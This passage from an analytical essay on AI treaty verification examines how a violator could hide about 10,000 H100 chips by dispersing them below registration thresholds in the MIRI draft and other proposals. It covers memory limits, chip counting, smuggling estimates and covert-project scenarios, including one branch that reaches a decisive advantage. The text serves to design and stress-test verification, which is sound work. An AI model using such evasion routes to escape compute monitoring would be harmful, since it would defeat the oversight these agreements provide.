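Dispersal lets a violator stay below nearly every declaration threshold in the published proposals. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest threshold, but it would still miss 10,000 H100s split into groups of 16 unless inspectors could prove that the groups worked together. A limit on the total number of missing chips would avoid this problem, because dispersal doesn't change the total. But public counts leave around a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times the 10,000 in this example.

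### What counts as one cluster

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states must register every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits a second.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

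The first condition doesn't apply to separate sites, and research agents fall far short of the second. MIRI chose 25 gigabits a second because it is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. It is 250 times the capacity of the 100-megabit line in the earlier examples. Even a central site that sends out new weights every hour would need only 2 to 4 gigabits a second.

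That leaves the third condition, which has no minimum speed. MIRI takes it to cover dispersed training, which seems right because each site in a training run needs the others' updates to continue. Whether it also covers research agents depends on the meaning of "workload", which isn't in the draft's list of definitions. If a workload is a single job, such as one agent's task, each site performs its own, and this condition doesn't make the sites one cluster. If it is the whole research project, a shared list of tasks is enough to make hundreds of sites one cluster.

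The broad reading would catch a hidden effort, but also many innocent people. Two university laboratories with ten H100s each might work on the same open-source software and send each other results. Together they would have 20 H100s and exchange the same sort of data as two hidden sites. A better test might be whether one party controls the sites and directs them to a common purpose. Inspectors would then need contracts, payments and staff records more than measurements of network traffic.

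Under either reading, inspectors would have trouble proving a link between sites. But the draft also bans states from breaking up a covered cluster to avoid registration, which gives inspectors another way to make a case. The register includes serial numbers where available, so if inspectors found 16 chips that had once belonged to a registered data centre, they could show a breach without tracing traffic between sites. This wouldn't help with chips that a violator bought in small lots and never registered.

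The draft also has a gap for research agents. It lets owners keep small stocks of chips unmonitored if they don't use them for "prohibited training", but it sets no matching condition for inference. Inspectors who found a small site running only agents would have to rely on the separate ban on research, so they would need to know what the agents were working on.

### Why the line is at 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly by working out how long training would take. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, few of whom own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

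This reasoning applies to one site at a time. If 625 such sites trained a model together and lost nothing to dispersal, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. A site's training time is also the wrong measure for research agents, because their output depends mainly on how many chips they have in total.

Still, the low threshold would make a violator's work harder. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits fills 16 H100s and leaves none for experiments, while Kimi K3 doesn't fit at all. A violator who stayed below the threshold would have to accept a smaller model or run the agents and their experiments at different sites, and no site could run an experiment on more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues mention that the threshold may have to come down to eight chips. Eight H100s could still run the 375-billion-weight model described earlier, but not the trillion-weight one.

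### The same 10,000 chips under different rules

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them, and only three set a limit on a site's computing speed. One is the MIRI draft. Of the other two, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above 10¹⁸. Rahman adds a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second if very fast links connected the machines inside them.

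An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that the MIRI draft uses as its standard. The table applies this figure to all four rules and shows whether the owner would have to register, license or report each site.

| Rule | Threshold in H100s | One site of 10,000 | 100 sites of 100 | 625 sites of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | Yes | Yes | Only if they count as networked |
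| *A Narrow Path* | about 101 | Yes | No | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,010 | Yes | No | No |
| US executive order | about 101,000 | No | No | No |

Each of the hundred sites falls below the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* by only one or two chips. If regulators counted 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, every site would need a licence. Even then, 200 sites of 50 chips each would not need one, so the exact threshold matters less than it seems.

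The higher thresholds were reasonable for their original purpose of controlling large training runs in large data centres, but they do very little against dispersed agents. The practical advantage of the MIRI draft is that an unregistered site with 100 H100s is itself a violation, whereas finding the same site under the other three rules would not prove one.

### Adding a limit on memory

Rahman noticed that the draft's definition is based on computing capacity and leaves out memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. In Rahman's example, a group of 50 older chips is just below 16 H100-equivalents but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory, over three times as much as 16 H100s. Such a group can hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can.

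Rahman therefore proposes that states also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI has added this limit to its definition.

Rahman estimates that, for dispersed training, this change would reduce the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50% more, which would raise the earlier figure of $31 million to about $46 million. MIRI's blog post, published before the paper, says the change "nearly doubles the cost" of training frontier-scale models. The two statements may refer to runs of different sizes, or Rahman may have revised the estimate. A state could afford either increase, so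 the bigger obstacle is probably having to run five times as many sites without being discovered.

The limit also affects sites that only run agents, though less severely, because running a model takes less memory than training it. K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes. They would fit in the 4,000 gigabytes of Rahman's example, with room for hundreds of agents' conversations, but not in 1,280 gigabytes. So the amendment would prevent any single unregistered site from running a model of K3's size.

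How long the amendment helps depends on how much capability developers can get from a given amount of memory. If they store weights as compactly as Moonshot AI does in K3, the 1,280-gigabyte limit allows about 2.3 trillion weights, with no memory set aside for conversations. The 375-billion-weight model needs less than a third of the limit even at 8 bits per weight. The amendment does not affect the 625 sites in the table, because 16 H100s have exactly the permitted amount of memory.

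### The burden on lawful owners

Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few lawful owners, since ordinary workstations and single eight-chip servers stay well below it. That is mostly right, but one passage in the paper describes the burden as if registration began at 4,000 gigabytes. The actual limit is 1,280 gigabytes, so a university laboratory with three older servers, each containing eight 80-gigabyte A100 chips, could have to register for the first time. Those servers have 1,920 gigabytes in total but count as fewer than eight H100-equivalents.

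Registration under the MIRI draft also requires that inspectors be able to visit the chips and that states update the register at least every 90 days. Before anyone moves AI chips, the state has to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

Many small owners would have to move their chips into a larger, monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be too burdensome, because the owners could keep using the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. They also suggest compensating owners, for example with cheaper electricity. But Epoch AI points out that some companies buy their own chips to have more control or keep their data private. Those companies would lose some of that control or privacy.

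The number of places to inspect rises steeply as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents. These figures include many data centres without AI chips and leave out AI chips in offices and laboratories, so they are only a rough guide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

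A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents might not last long, either. As algorithms improve, fewer chips can do the same work, so the threshold has to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. The table shows how far it would have to fall at three rates of progress. The slowest is Rahman's assumption for a world with a treaty, made after corresponding with the team behind the draft. The middle one is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, and the fastest is the more recent estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

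| Years after the treaty starts | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

At the historical rate, the threshold would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their answer is to slow the decline with the ban on research. Dispersed research agents are a problem for the draft because, if they succeed and their discoveries spread, they speed up the decline that makes small sites dangerous.

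The draft lets the head of its technical body change the size threshold for covered clusters immediately if waiting would be a security risk. After 30 days, the change needs the approval of both the United States and China, and either could have reasons to refuse.

### Counting chips instead of sites

An agreement could instead limit how many chips each state is unable to account for. The calculation is a simple subtraction:

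unaccounted chips = chips acquired − chips found − chips certified as destroyed.

Dispersal doesn't change the result of a chip count. If 10,000 chips disappear, the count is short by 10,000 whether they sit in one building or in 625.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to remain workable as thresholds fall, because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. The MIRI draft already requires inspectors to follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. But it requires states to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside covered clusters, because Scher and colleagues don't expect many to be missing.

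It would be hard to count chips accurately enough to notice that 10,000 were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, and 10,000 is only 0.05% of that, so the inspectors' count would have to be right to within one chip in 2,000.

Public counts are far from that. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips untraced. Bookkeeping mistakes can be that large. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents.

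Governments could do much better than outside researchers, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes an agreement in which the United States and China jointly control new chips and track down the old ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on a blog whose author helped write the scenario, reports that the forecasters estimate the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Out of 20.2 million chips, that would still leave about 300,000 missing.

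### What smuggling shows

The best evidence of how many chips can disappear comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then find a buyer. To estimate how many chips were diverted, the researchers added up allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. They assumed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. To estimate how many chips were sold, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number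 of chips each might sell. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is encouraging, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved smuggling.

Other estimates are of similar size. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one kilowatt each, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but the estimate comes almost a year later.

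Counting chips can reveal a gap that no one would see from outside a building. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found equipment with only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is five times the size of the effort in the earlier example. The counts don't show where those chips went, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none of them reached China.

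Small purchases are already common in the trade in restricted chips. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while a $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to identify likely routes for these chips, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. University purchases are especially hard to judge because universities have obvious lawful uses for small clusters.

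Chips need not go missing under a treaty at the same rate as they do under today's export controls. Those controls mostly concern the sale, and nobody systematically tracks a chip afterwards. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. Under a treaty, both governments would have agreed to the tracking, and new chips would be much harder to divert. But a government that wanted to keep back some of the chips already smuggled could plausibly claim not to know where they were.

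### Checking where chips are

Chips whose location can be verified would make the counting easier. Rahman describes a method where a server at a known place sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location further.

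A check like this can show that a chip sold in one country hasn't moved to a distant one, but it is less useful for telling a declared data centre from a small building in the next town. For detecting dispersed sites within one country, chips that stopped replying would be a more helpful sign. Rahman notes that if many stopped at once, the authorities would know that something was wrong.

Ten thousand silent chips might not stand out, though. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips break down for good each year, that is about 200,000 chips, or 20 times the number a violator would need. Without the MIRI draft's rule about certifying the destruction of broken chips, a state could explain away almost any gap as ordinary wear.

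Current chips don't have this feature, and Rahman doubts that governments can add it to many of them. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install the necessary software, and that a state could probably defeat today's security. They expect chips with reliable built-in controls to take two to five years to develop.

Rahman also discusses chips that need a time-limited licence to keep working. Such licences would be a stronger measure against research agents, since a missing chip would become useless when its licence ran out. A related design allows fast connections only within approved groups of chips, but research agents don't need fast connections between sites.

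### Is the remainder too small to matter?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a hidden effort could exist for years without becoming dangerous. In one branch of their scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.5% as much computing as everyone else uses for that research. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

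If that is right, 10,000 H100-equivalents are a minor concern, since they amount to a fiftieth of the covert project's computing power. The violator's stock would also shrink over time, because hidden chips wear out and tracking would make them hard to replace. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if all new chips are controlled, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

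The covert project is stronger than the comparison with 200 million chips suggests. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The covert project would have more than twice the 234,000 H100s that Anthropic's research budget could have rented in 2025. It would lack Anthropic's staff and partners, but better research agents could partly make up for that.

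Delay also increases the number of chips left missing. Finding 98.5% of the chips would leave 300,000 missing today, but three million if the total grew to 200 million.

The more serious objection is that the amount of computing a violator needs keeps falling. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in about three and a half years 10,000 H100-equivalents could do what 500,000 do now. At six times a year it would take just over two years, and at Rahman's slower rate of 1.5 almost ten. These figures assume that the hidden project can use the gains and that they work as well in small experiments as in large ones, which is doubtful for some methods. *AI 2040* recommends making all AI research public, so the covert project in its scenario could read about other people's discoveries. The scenario's answer is to rely more on additional computing, which helps declared companies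 and can't be copied, than on new algorithms. The MIRI draft would ban the research instead, so a violator would have to make more of the discoveries itself.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that this limits how long an agreement can last. The post argues that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The forecasters disagree about the more immediate danger. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

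A limit on missing chips would have to fall over time, just like a limit on the size of a site. If negotiators decided that 100,000 unaccounted-for H100-equivalents were tolerable now, the limit two years later would have to be about 44,000 at Rahman's slower rate, or 11,000 at the historical one. To meet the lower limit, inspectors would have to keep finding chips that had escaped every earlier search, or wait for them to break.
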